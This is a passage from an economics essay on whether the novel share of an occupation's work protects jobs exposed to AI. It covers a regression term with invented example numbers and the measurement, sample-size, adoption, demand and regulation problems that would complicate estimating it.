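| k: the product | Exposure does more harm where work is novel | Novelty gives no protection | Novelty protects exposed jobs |

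Suppose b is −20, c is 0 and k is 50, with growth in percentage points. Full exposure then changes growth by −20 + 50N. It costs an occupation 20 points if none of its work is novel, 14 points if 12% is, and nothing if 40% is. (The numbers are invented.)

Nobody appears to have run this regression. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closest, by grouping exposed occupations by the level of performance they require. Demand was falling for occupations with low requirements, while those with high requirements grew faster than average. This pattern would be consistent with a positive k if high requirements reflected a need for novelty, but they may only reflect how difficult the work is.

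The main obstacle is the lack of data on novelty shares. Researchers could use the German survey question about how often workers face new tasks as a rough substitute, but only with answers from before ChatGPT. Later answers would be misleading because automating familiar cases raises the share of novel cases in the remaining work. Researchers would also need to rate exposure for familiar cases only. Otherwise, raters might already have given lower scores to tasks with many novel cases, and the exposure score (E) would partly reflect the novelty share (N).

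Errors in the two measures would make k look smaller than it is. If random error accounts for 30% of the variation in exposure and 40% of the variation in novelty, and the two are unrelated, the estimated k would be about 42% of its true value (0.7 × 0.6).

The sample may also be too small. For workers aged 22 to 25, the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations has a standard error of 3.6 points. If a researcher measured this gap separately for occupations with high and low novelty shares, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be about twice as large. The gaps would have to differ by about 14 points to stand out clearly from chance.

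Slow adoption could completely hide the effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most and fell least in the states where use is just emerging. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, so an occupation with familiar work may have kept its staff only because employers haven't yet tried to automate it.

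Demand can reverse the sign of k. If demand is elastic enough that a low novelty share means more jobs, as in the earlier formula, the regression would give a negative k even if people still did all the novel work. Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to novelty. The Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributes part of the shortage of radiologists to an ageing population.

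Regulation could bias the result in either direction. If a law requires a licensed person to approve every decision, people keep that work however familiar it is. When such laws mostly cover occupations with many novel cases, k would be positive even if novelty protected no jobs. Laws that cover repetitive work, such as approving standard prescriptions, would make novelty look less important than it is. Comparing occupations with similar licensing rules could reduce this bias, but would leave even fewer occupations to compare.
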